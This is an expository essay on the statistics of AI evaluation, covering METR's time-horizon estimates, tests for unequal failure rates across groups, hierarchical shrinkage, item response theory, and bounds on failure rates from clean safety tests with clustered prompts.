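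Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five long, public machine-learning research tasks. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, scores rose from 0% to 100% on one task, 25% to 100% on another, 25% to 86% on a third and 50% to 100% on a fourth. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 seems unusually strong.

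The check exposed a real dependence, but its likely cause was a difference between kinds of task, not the leak METR was looking for. The 12-hour horizon partly reflects how many optimisation tasks were in the suite, so an evaluator who cared about other work would have reason to prefer the estimate of 7 hours. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, greater than any choice in the analysis.

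### Errors in the human times

The standard fit treats each task's length as exact, but people differ a lot in speed. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are mostly estimates. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human times.

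Noise in the task lengths doesn't simply average out, because the longest recorded lengths tend to be too high, as the highest values in noisy measurements do. A model that solves those tasks therefore appears able to handle longer work than it can. METR first tried capping every length at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

METR then used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds more noise to the data to estimate what the result would be with no noise. METR added random errors of several sizes to the task lengths, made 200 noisy datasets at each size, fitted a trend to the resulting horizons, and extended it back to zero noise. For the standard fit, this lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Across the versions METR tried, the correction to the logistic model was about 25–40%.

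That correction is very uncertain because it extends a trend into a region with no data. Adding as much noise as the lengths probably already contain increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR says it cannot rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

Another error in the human times works in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would probably have needed longer to finish it, but that attempt doesn't enter the average. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, defended this choice for METR in January 2026, saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Correcting only one of the two errors doesn't improve the estimate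 if the other is as large.

METR correctly concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates within the existing confidence intervals, but an interval of 5 to 66 hours is wide enough to include very different estimates. The private-task estimate with the noise correction is less than half the headline figure and still falls just inside.

### Testing the shared slope on held-out families

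METR used leave-one-family-out validation to judge which choice is better, because comparing estimates shows only how much a choice matters. For each pair of a model and a task family, it refitted the curve without that model's attempts on that family, used the new curve to predict the model's success on the missing tasks, and compared the predictions with the recorded results. Leaving out whole families matters because tasks within a family can be nearly alike. If METR had removed one task at a time, the model's results on near-duplicates would have made the missing result too easy to predict.

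The standard method fits a separate slope for each model. METR also tried pulling the slopes towards their average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. At the limit, where all models share one slope, the error was the lowest of all the methods on both of METR's measures.

The homogeneity assumption that all models share one slope could be tested, and it did well. It means that success falls off with task length at the same rate for GPT-4 as for Opus 4.6, even though their horizons are very different. This can't be exactly true, but with only about 80 task families, estimates of each model's own slope are so noisy that a common slope predicts better. The common-slope fit gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, which the noise correction changes by 6%, less than it changes the estimates from the other fits.

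Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result with a different split. They divided 79 families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in twelve ways. The shared slope did better than separate slopes on eleven of the twelve scores.

They then dropped another uniformity assumption, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and fitted one rising curve for all the models, with its shape estimated from the data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. The new method did better than the shared-slope formula on all twelve scores. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest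 models. METR had also tried flexible curves, with a separate one for each model, but these had not helped.

One uniformity assumption passed a test on held-out data and another failed. Both tests were possible because the suite has many tasks at the relevant lengths, attempted by many models.

### Tasks the data do not cover

The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so there are none to hold out. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same roughly linear relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty might level off or climb steeply, and a check on the existing tasks would give the same result either way. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it warned there that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite.

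A task's difficulty for models, as distinct from the time it takes humans, is easier to account for. The March analysis left it out, along with a fully Bayesian model and an allowance for people's failed attempts, because they required too large a change to the method. Nguyen and Fithian included it in their second statistical model, which gives each task its own difficulty, made up of a part that human time explains, a part shared with its family and a part unique to the task. The data can support this because 26 models attempted the same tasks, so a task that is hard for all of them given its length stands out. For a task that no model has attempted, only the human time is available, and the rest of its difficulty is unknown.

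The gaps are widest for kinds of work that the suite leaves out. Kwa reports for METR that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and a job's price, which should reflect the hours the job takes.

Even within AI research, success depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, when used on its own work, had success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and about 9 minutes from Google's. Horizons projected from benchmark scores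 onto METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Those ratios probably overstate the failure of METR's test. The longer figures are projections from another index, not results on METR's tasks, and METR's human times are for people new to a task. Someone who already knows the code could be several times faster. The comparison is still a useful kind of evidence because it checks the benchmark against outcomes from another source.

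### The trend and its extrapolation

Much of the interest in METR's work is in the trend. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon among models doubled about every seven months. This doubling time is more stable than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, an error in human times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but always changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

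If every recorded human time were twice the true one, every horizon would double too. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would move up without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope. Suppose the recorded lengths are correct for the shortest tasks but become steadily more overstated, reaching three times the true length for tasks 10,000 times longer. The logarithm of 3 is about 12% of the logarithm of 10,000, so true horizons would be growing 12% more slowly than the chart shows, and the doubling time would be about 14% longer. Kwa uses a similar argument to defend the long-run trend. But he also passes on a colleague's objection that most long tasks have no human times, so a systematic error in their recorded lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

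ErnestScribbler names one such error that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. METR may well have records that would show whether this happened, and ErnestScribbler has asked for them.

Changing the tasks affected the recent trend more than changing the analysis did. When METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The two trends also cover somewhat different sets of models.

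Extending the trend into the future also requires an assumption about the shape of growth. An outside reanalysis in early 2026 gave every task its own difficulty and every model its own ability, then fitted four curves for how ability grows over time: a straight line, which corresponds to steady doubling of the horizon, two that could curve upwards, and one that levelled off. All four fitted the data about equally well, with the same average squared error of 0.067 and very similar scores for predicting left-out results, but their forecasts differed greatly. The horizon always reaches one month eventually under the first three curves and almost never does under the one that levels off.

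A METR researcher replied that the organisation has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the shapes would probably fit those early models poorly. He expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating curve to do best. This was a good objection, because the early data could help distinguish the shapes. When the reanalysis was extended to all the models, the four shapes still scored within about three points of each other, and the conclusion stood. Its author also doubted that the early models were relevant, since the trend has a well-known bend around 2024.

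The two sides also disagreed about the 80% horizon. "An 80% chance on an hour-long task" can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length, or to a task drawn at random from all hour-long tasks. The second definition matters to someone who wants to delegate work, and it gives a lower horizon because a few very hard tasks pull the success rate down. The two horizons differed by roughly a factor of ten in the reanalysis. METR replied that its method is closer to the random-task version, since the fit includes every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task version is the right one, but his model gave 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's for recent models. He thought the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty. The recorded data can help with that dispute because they show which lengths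 are estimates.

### The November 2026 update

METR has since changed the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they also state in the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

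The longer tasks address the missing upper end of the curve, though the accuracy of their lengths will matter as much as it did for the old tasks. The open-ended tasks test the assumption that results on automatically scored work also hold for other work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On tasks where a program can check the answer, by contrast, some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The March analysis could not have revealed that difference, because it varied only how METR analysed automatically scored tasks.

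## Testing for equal failure rates across recorded groups

METR could compare optimisation tasks with other work because it had recorded the family of every task. An evaluator can likewise check whether failure rates are equal across strata if they know the stratum of each case and have tested cases from every stratum.

### A test of equal rates

The usual tool is the chi-squared test. Take the version of the company's assistant in which context A had 2 failures in 800 prompts and context B had 8 in 200. If both contexts shared one failure rate, the best estimate of it would be the pooled 1%. The test adds up how far each observed rate r lies from the pooled rate p, relative to the random variation that n prompts would produce anyway:

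Q = Σ n(r − p)² ÷ [p(1 − p)]

A contributes 800 × 0.0075² and B contributes 200 × 0.03². Dividing their sum by 0.0099 gives Q = 22.7. If the two strata had equal failure rates, Q would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can reject the idea that A and B fail equally often. Cochran's Q, which researchers use to check whether several studies agree, is nearly the same sum but uses each study's own variance in place of p(1 − p)/n.

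The 3.84 threshold is an approximation that by convention needs at least five expected failures in each stratum, and B has only two. An exact test avoids the approximation by calculating the proportion of ways to distribute ten failures over 1,000 prompts that put eight or more in B. That proportion is below 1 in 10,000, so the conclusion holds here.

A difference is much harder to detect in a small stratum. Suppose one stratum has 10 of the 1,000 prompts and a 10% failure rate, while the other prompts have a 1% failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in that stratum is 0.9^10, or 35%, and the chance of seeing exactly one is 39%. One failure isn't enough to show a difference, because with about 11 failures overall, any given 10 prompts would include at least one about 10% of the time by luck alone. (The formula for Q gives 7.4 in this case, which would wrongly count as significant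 because the stratum's expected number of failures is only 0.11.) The evaluator needs at least two failures in the ten prompts, which happens 26% of the time, so the test misses a tenfold difference about three times out of four.

A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the rates are equal. The confidence interval for the stratum is more informative. After no failures in 10 prompts, for example, the Wilson interval still reaches 28%. With very large samples, a significant result can reflect a difference too small to affect most decisions. With a million prompts in each of two strata, failure rates of 1.00% and 1.05% give a clearly significant Q of about 12.

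Testing every pair of strata separately creates false alarms. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured this for models instead of strata, but the arithmetic is similar. He simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing all six pairs at the usual 5% threshold produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations, while a single overall test produced one in about 5%. In real data from six small models answering 1,497 exam questions, 5 of the 15 pairs looked different before he corrected for the number of comparisons, and 3 did afterwards.

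The test is less reliable if the evaluator chooses the groups after looking at the results. In their review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out that small groups are hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance.

### One ranking for 116 languages

Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, records the language of each prompt, so researchers can check whether one ranking of models suits all its users. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, did this with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes, then 388 more, each to the votes from one language, language family, type of task or combination of these.

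The global ranking fit individual votes poorly, giving the actual winner a probability of 70% or more in only about a tenth of them. Rankings for a language or language family fit their own votes much better, while rankings for a type of task did little better than the global one. The top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average when the ranking used votes from only one language family. Grok-4, third overall, came last of 52 for the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

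Moondra and colleagues stress that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair of models, but this could happen without any difference between groups. If users in every group preferred the better model of a pair 64% of the time, 36 of every 100 votes would go the other way and cancel 36 of the remaining 64, for a total of 72.

The smaller rankings also have an advantage because Moondra and colleagues scored them on the same votes they had used to fit them. A ranking of 52 models has 51 free parameters, and some groups have as few as 50 votes. For creative writing in Italian, the method put four models in a complete order even though voters had compared only two of the six possible pairs.

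Moondra and colleagues also report that five well-chosen rankings cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. They count a vote as covered if at least one of the five gives its winner a high enough probability. By that standard, a ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote between models with sufficiently different scores, whatever users think.

A better argument for real differences is that grouping votes at random, or by the hour, produced much flatter rankings than grouping them by language. The comparison is fair if the random groups are as small as the language groups. Arena also doesn't publish who cast each vote, so a few prolific voters could decide the ranking for a rarely used language.

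*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that scores answers instead of counting votes, supports a milder version of the claim. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average when models answered in each language, but in 36 of the 91 languages it wasn't the best model. The rankings for individual languages still correlated strongly with the overall ranking. An overall ranking can therefore be roughly right and still put the wrong model first for a particular language.

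### When the difference comes from the mix

Two groups can also have different failure rates because they contain different items. In *OCTAVE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 11 systems, each combining a model with an agent program, build 180 browser games, and then checked whether each game met its share of 1,800 requirements. They scored every requirement for difficulty and split the list into four equal groups, from Easy to Extreme. The systems met 39.54% of the Easy requirements and 29.25% of the Extreme ones, a gap of 10.28 points before rounding.

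That looks like an effect of difficulty. But the requirements came from four sets of games, and within each set the pattern mostly disappears.

| Set of games | Requirements | Easy | Extreme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player requests, desktop | 750 | 18.34% | 20.48% | +2.14 |
| Player requests, mobile | 750 | 37.80% | 36.69% | −1.11 |
| Rebuilt commercial mechanics | 200 | 56.91% | 49.73% | −7.18 |
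| Expert designs | 100 | 72.11% | 72.73% | +0.62 |
| All sets pooled | 1,800 | 39.54% | 29.25% | −10.28 |
| All sets, with fixed shares | 1,800 | 33.7% | 33.4% | −0.33 |

Each pooled rate is a weighted average of the rates in the four sets. The weights differ between the groups because a larger share of the Easy requirements than of the Extreme ones came from sets where the systems did well. The last row weights both groups by each set's share of all 1,800 requirements, which shrinks the gap from 10.28 points to 0.33. In two of the four sets, the systems did slightly better on the Extreme requirements.

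The strongest form of this effect, in which a difference in the pooled data reverses inside every group, is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose the company's old assistant failed on 1% of 800 prompts from context A and 4% of 200 prompts from B, or 1.6% overall. The new version fails on 0.5% of 200 prompts from A and 3% of 800 from B, or 2.5% overall. The new version is better in both contexts but looks worse overall because the evaluator tested it mostly in B, the harder one.

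Adjusting for the mix of designs can also widen a gap. In OCTAVE, the systems met 28.4% of the published requirements for desktop games and 38.6% for mobile games. All the expert designs, which had high pass rates, were desktop games. Without them, the desktop rate falls to 23.9%, and the gap grows from 10.2 to 14.7 percentage points.

The adjustment only covers recorded differences. Even with the sources matched, the desktop and mobile games had different specifications, and the automated grader assessed some requirements in a separate step for many of the desktop games. An evaluator who holds composition fixed still has to decide which other differences could matter.

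### Differences that are not defects

A gap that remains after the adjustment may still not be caused by a flaw in the model. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome will usually perform unequally across groups if their data differ.

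Even the best predictor possible with the available information about each patient can have different error rates in different groups. For example, in one group, half the patients have a 10% risk of a disease and half have a 90% risk. The most accurate prediction is "no" for the first half and "yes" for the second, which is wrong for 10% of the patients. In another group, everyone has a 40% risk. The most accurate prediction is "no" for all of them, which is wrong for 40%.

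Pfohl and colleagues suggest a comparison that controls for such differences. The evaluator picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as patients' recorded characteristics, and reweights the whole population so that the variable has the same distribution as in the group. The evaluator then subtracts the model's performance on the reweighted population from its performance on the group. If the difference is zero, the variable accounts for the gap. In US census data, personal characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 than when they predicted whether someone had public health insurance.

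A model that predicts poorly can still pass this comparison. If the outcome depends on the characteristics in the same way in every group, any model that ignores group membership will show no gap after controlling for them. If the data come from a biased selection of people, neither the raw nor the controlled rates are reliable without an explicit assumption about how the selection worked.

Pfohl and colleagues worked with prediction models, but the distinction also applies to the company's assistant. B's 4% failure rate should count against the 2% release rule whatever its cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. More training may help if the model handles B's questions badly, but won't help much if the questions are ambiguous.

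### Partial pooling and shrinkage

With many small groups, an evaluator can pool them all, which assumes equal failure rates, or estimate each group's rate separately, so that 1 failure in 10 prompts gives an estimate of 10%. Bi and colleagues describe the range between these options by writing each group's value as a shared part plus a departure. Pooling assumes every departure is zero, and separate estimation leaves the departures unrestricted.

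A hierarchical model takes a middle position, assuming that the strata's rates differ but come from one common distribution. This is the assumption of exchangeability. It is reasonable when the evaluator knows nothing beforehand that would make one stratum riskier than another, so that swapping their names would change nothing. The model then moves each stratum's observed rate towards the overall mean, and it moves rates based on little data furthest. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the rates and the sampling errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the formula is

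estimate = μ + B(r − μ), with B = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here μ is the overall mean, r is the stratum's observed rate, τ is how much strata typically differ from one another, and s is the sampling error of r.

The stratum with 1 failure in 10 prompts has an observed failure rate of 10%, and the overall mean is 1%. The sampling variance s² is 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 10, so s is about 9.5 percentage points. If strata typically differ by 1 point (τ = 1), B is 1 ÷ (1 + 90), or 0.011, and the estimate is 1 + 0.011 × 9 = 1.1%. If they typically differ by 10 points (τ = 10), B is 100 ÷ (100 + 90), or 0.53, and the estimate is 5.7%. The estimate from the same ten prompts can therefore be well below or well above the company's 2% limit, depending on τ.

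The shape of the distribution also matters. A normal distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 10 points gives many strata negative failure rates, which is impossible. That standard deviation is also slightly above the maximum possible for rates between 0 and 100% that average 1%. The maximum is 9.95 points, which occurs when 1% of strata always fail and the rest never do. A beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100%, gives different results.

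| Spread between strata | Estimate, normal distribution | Estimate, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 5 points | 3.0% | 7.9% |
| 10 points | 5.7% | not possible |

At a spread of 5 points, the beta distribution puts most strata's failure rates close to zero and a few much higher. One failure in ten prompts is then a strong sign that a stratum has one of the higher rates. Models of this kind can work with few trials. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a mixture of beta distributions fitted to 5 trials per task closely matched the results from 80 trials. The same method can estimate how much performance varies between prompt templates.

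Evaluators usually estimate τ from the strata they have tested. With only two strata, the estimate is little better than a guess, and when failures are rare it can fall to zero. Mandujano Reyes simulated clustered pass-or-fail data and found that standard software could estimate the variation between clusters as zero without any clear sign of a problem. B is then also zero and every stratum gets the overall mean, so the model reproduces the homogeneity assumption it was meant to relax.

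Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average across strata, but it makes an unusually dangerous stratum look safer by pulling its estimate towards the safe majority. METR's shared slope was an extreme case of shrinkage, and it predicted held-out tasks better than separate slopes did. A company that wants to find its worst context, rather than predict well overall, should also look at the unshrunk rates and their intervals.

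Exchangeability also lets us predict the failure rate of an untested stratum as the overall mean, with an uncertainty that depends on τ. For context C, the prediction is only as good as the claim that C is like a random draw from the same population as A and B. If C is untested because it is a customer's private network, the reason it went untested may also make its failure rate different.

### A trial that pooled across tasks

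In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main outcome, set in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%; P = 0.759). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was compatible with the models making success about a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely. No individual task showed a significant difference either. The closest was cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3%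 without (P = 0.059).

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model that pooled the five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that language models made success 1.42 times as likely on a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive.

Pooling changed what was being estimated as well as the precision. The first ratio is about finishing three hard tasks in a row, which only nine people did. The second is about a hypothetical new task that resembles the five in the trial, so it assumes the tasks are exchangeable. There is some reason to doubt that, because participants got useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Hong and colleagues' alternative statistical models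 gave similar pooled estimates, but they used the same five tasks.

The pre-registered and pooled comparisons don't contradict each other. Based on the pooled estimate, a reasonable best guess is that the models helped a little, but its interval also includes no effect and some harm.

The trial also shows how little tests of equality can detect. Hong and colleagues tested whether the models' effect on cell culture depended on participants' reasoning ability, biology experience, experience with language models or use of YouTube. No test was significant, with P values from 0.12 to 0.90. But the trial could barely detect the overall effect on this task, and comparing the effect between two halves of the sample doubles the standard error. Each half has half the data, which raises the standard error by a factor of about 1.4, and subtracting one half's estimate from the other's raises it by the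 same factor again.

### Questions as a sample from a larger population

Hierarchical models can treat individual questions the way the earlier examples treated strata. Keller and colleagues, whose NIST publication separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, use generalized linear mixed models for this. In its simplest form, such a model is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + q

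where p is the chance that a given AI system answers a given question correctly, a is the system's ability, and q is how easy the question is. The model assumes that the values of q come from a common distribution, usually a normal one.

One study applied this method to 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. For accuracy on the fixed benchmark, the common formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide because it includes variation from the choice of questions, and a fixed benchmark has none. For accuracy on the wider universe of questions, the same intervals are valid but wider than necessary. Asking each question several times narrows them, and the mixed model narrows them further. Two systems can differ significantly on the fixed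 benchmark but not in the wider universe.

The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. NIST says that the mixed model gives estimates similar to those of the simpler methods when it is well specified, and that it offers some ways to check its assumptions. The model also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the tested systems, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for those systems. Stratifying by those labels would therefore have done little to separate the questions the systems tended to get right from those they tended to get wrong.

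### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, goes one step further. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that system i passes item j is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. Because the model estimates difficulty separately, it can compare systems that attempted different items.

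This method addresses the problem that made the company's new assistant look worse than the old one. In the simulations in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), simple averages failed substantially when each system had results on only some of the items and the items differed a lot in difficulty, and the two problems made each other worse. The paper recommends reporting item-response rankings next to simple averages, though it lacks a test on real data. The method can also save evaluators money. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, reports that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance on the full set.

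Its reliability for AI evaluation is uncertain. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard estimation tools were developed for human testing, where many people answer relatively few items. AI benchmarks have far more items and fewer test-takers, and the abilities of AI systems may be skewed or form clusters. An exam board can estimate a question's difficulty and discrimination from thousands of students. With 22 models, both parameters are estimated from only 22 systems' answers, which provide even less independent information if several of the systems are versions of the same model.

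The basic model also gives each system a single ability. This is a new homogeneity assumption, and it fails for a chatbot that reliably refuses requests about weapons but not requests about drugs. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, examines the assumption by fitting models with one to ten separate abilities and comparing how well they predict held-out results. It also tests for differential item functioning, which occurs when systems from one group, such as one developer's models, pass an item more or less often than equally able systems from another.

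A test for differential item functioning checks whether failure rates are equal when ability is held fixed, much as Li and colleagues compared difficulty levels with the sources held fixed. It has the same weakness as the chi-squared test, because there may be only a handful of systems in each group for a given item.

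## What a clean test shows when failures are concentrated

Hierarchical models and item response theory both use the failures an evaluation records, but many safety tests record none. The pooled failure rate is then zero, the chi-squared formula divides by zero, and any conclusion about the true rate depends on the model the evaluator assumes.

### The bound for a test with no failures

The usual choice is the binomial model, in which every trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have exactly a 5% chance:

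(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of 520 prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, the figure in Kaur's counterexample. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%. For n prompts, the bound p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, p is roughly 3/n, which doctors know as the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the rule gives 0.58%.

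*R-BED* (2026), a framework for assuring AI systems, gives 29 as the number of clean trials needed to bound the failure rate below 10%, with 299 needed for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the rule of three but warns that zero detected events do not show a treatment is harmless. Reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long.

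The simple textbook confidence interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, is useless for a clean test. Its width is zero when every answer gets the same grade, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur asks how much a clean test should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses, a risky one in which the harm rate is p and an acceptable one in which it is half that. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

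Λ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n

and multiplying the odds of the risky hypothesis by Λ gives the odds after the test. With 520 prompts and p at 1 in 100, Λ is 0.07, so the odds fall almost fourteenfold. At 1 in 1,000 it is 0.77, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 0.97, which is hardly evidence at all.

Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can move the odds, for a given testing budget, the evidential ceiling. These are the numbers of clean prompts needed at each harm rate:

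| What the clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the risky hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Would happen less than 5% of the time at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row applies to a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean test can't halve the odds if the harm rate in question is below about 1 in 72,000.

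Kaur uses the same ratio to defend benchmarks against the view that they prove nothing. With 520 prompts and a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful output. Both results favour the acceptable hypothesis, because a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. Finding only one favours it by a factor of about seven. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a single harmful output counts against the model and provides 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

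The ratio also applies to people who attack a model by hand. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence. But one such trial can be worth a lot. If the expert would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds ninefold. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do that at a rate of 1 in 1,000. (Measuring the 90% requires a positive control, a model known to have the harmful behaviour.)

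### When prompts come in families

Unequal failure rates alone don't invalidate these formulas. If an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts independently from the deployment mixture, each draw has the same overall chance of failing, so the binomial bound holds for the average rate even if one stratum fails far more often than another. The bound may not hold when several prompts come from one source, such as ten rewordings of a template or ten runs of one task, because the draws are then not independent.

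Suppose half of all templates never cause a failure and the other half cause one 20% of the time, so the average failure rate is 10%. Ten independent prompts from different templates would all pass 0.9^10 = 35% of the time. Ten prompts from a single template would always all pass if the template is safe and would all pass 0.8^10 = 11% of the time if it isn't, which averages to 55%.

This happens with any mixture of rates. The curve (1 − x)^n bends upwards, so its average over several rates is higher than its value at the average rate. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to check the security of systems, proves the corresponding result for successes: replacing varied success rates with their mean overstates how productive repeated attempts are.

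Intra-cluster correlation measures how alike the outcomes in one family are. For pass-or-fail results with average rate q, it is

ρ = (variance of the rate between families) ÷ [q(1 − q)]

In the example, the variance is 0.1² = 0.01 and q(1 − q) is 0.09, so ρ is 0.11. ρ would be 0 if all families had the same failure rate and 1 if every family either always failed or never failed.

The correlation inflates the uncertainty of the average. The variance of the number of failures among m prompts is m × q(1 − q) if they are independent. In a family, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ × q(1 − q), so the total is

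m × q(1 − q) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise average. The idea comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to test sets in which one person wrote several of the texts, and notes that a design effect of 1.5 widens a confidence interval by about 22%.

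Suppose a new version of the company's assistant passes all 1,000 prompts, which the evaluator made by writing ten variants of each of 100 templates. The binomial bound on the failure rate is 0.30%. If the correlation between variants of the same template is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, the effective sample size is 526, and the bound rises to 0.57%.

Kaur calls that substitution a rough heuristic, because the design effect describes the variance of an average and not the chance of seeing no failures. The beta-binomial model calculates that chance directly. It assumes that the families' failure rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on what language models gain from repeated attempts, shows how to set them from q and ρ:

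a = q(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − q)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The chance that a family of m prompts has no failures is then the product of the terms

1 − a/(a + b + j), for j from 0 to m − 1

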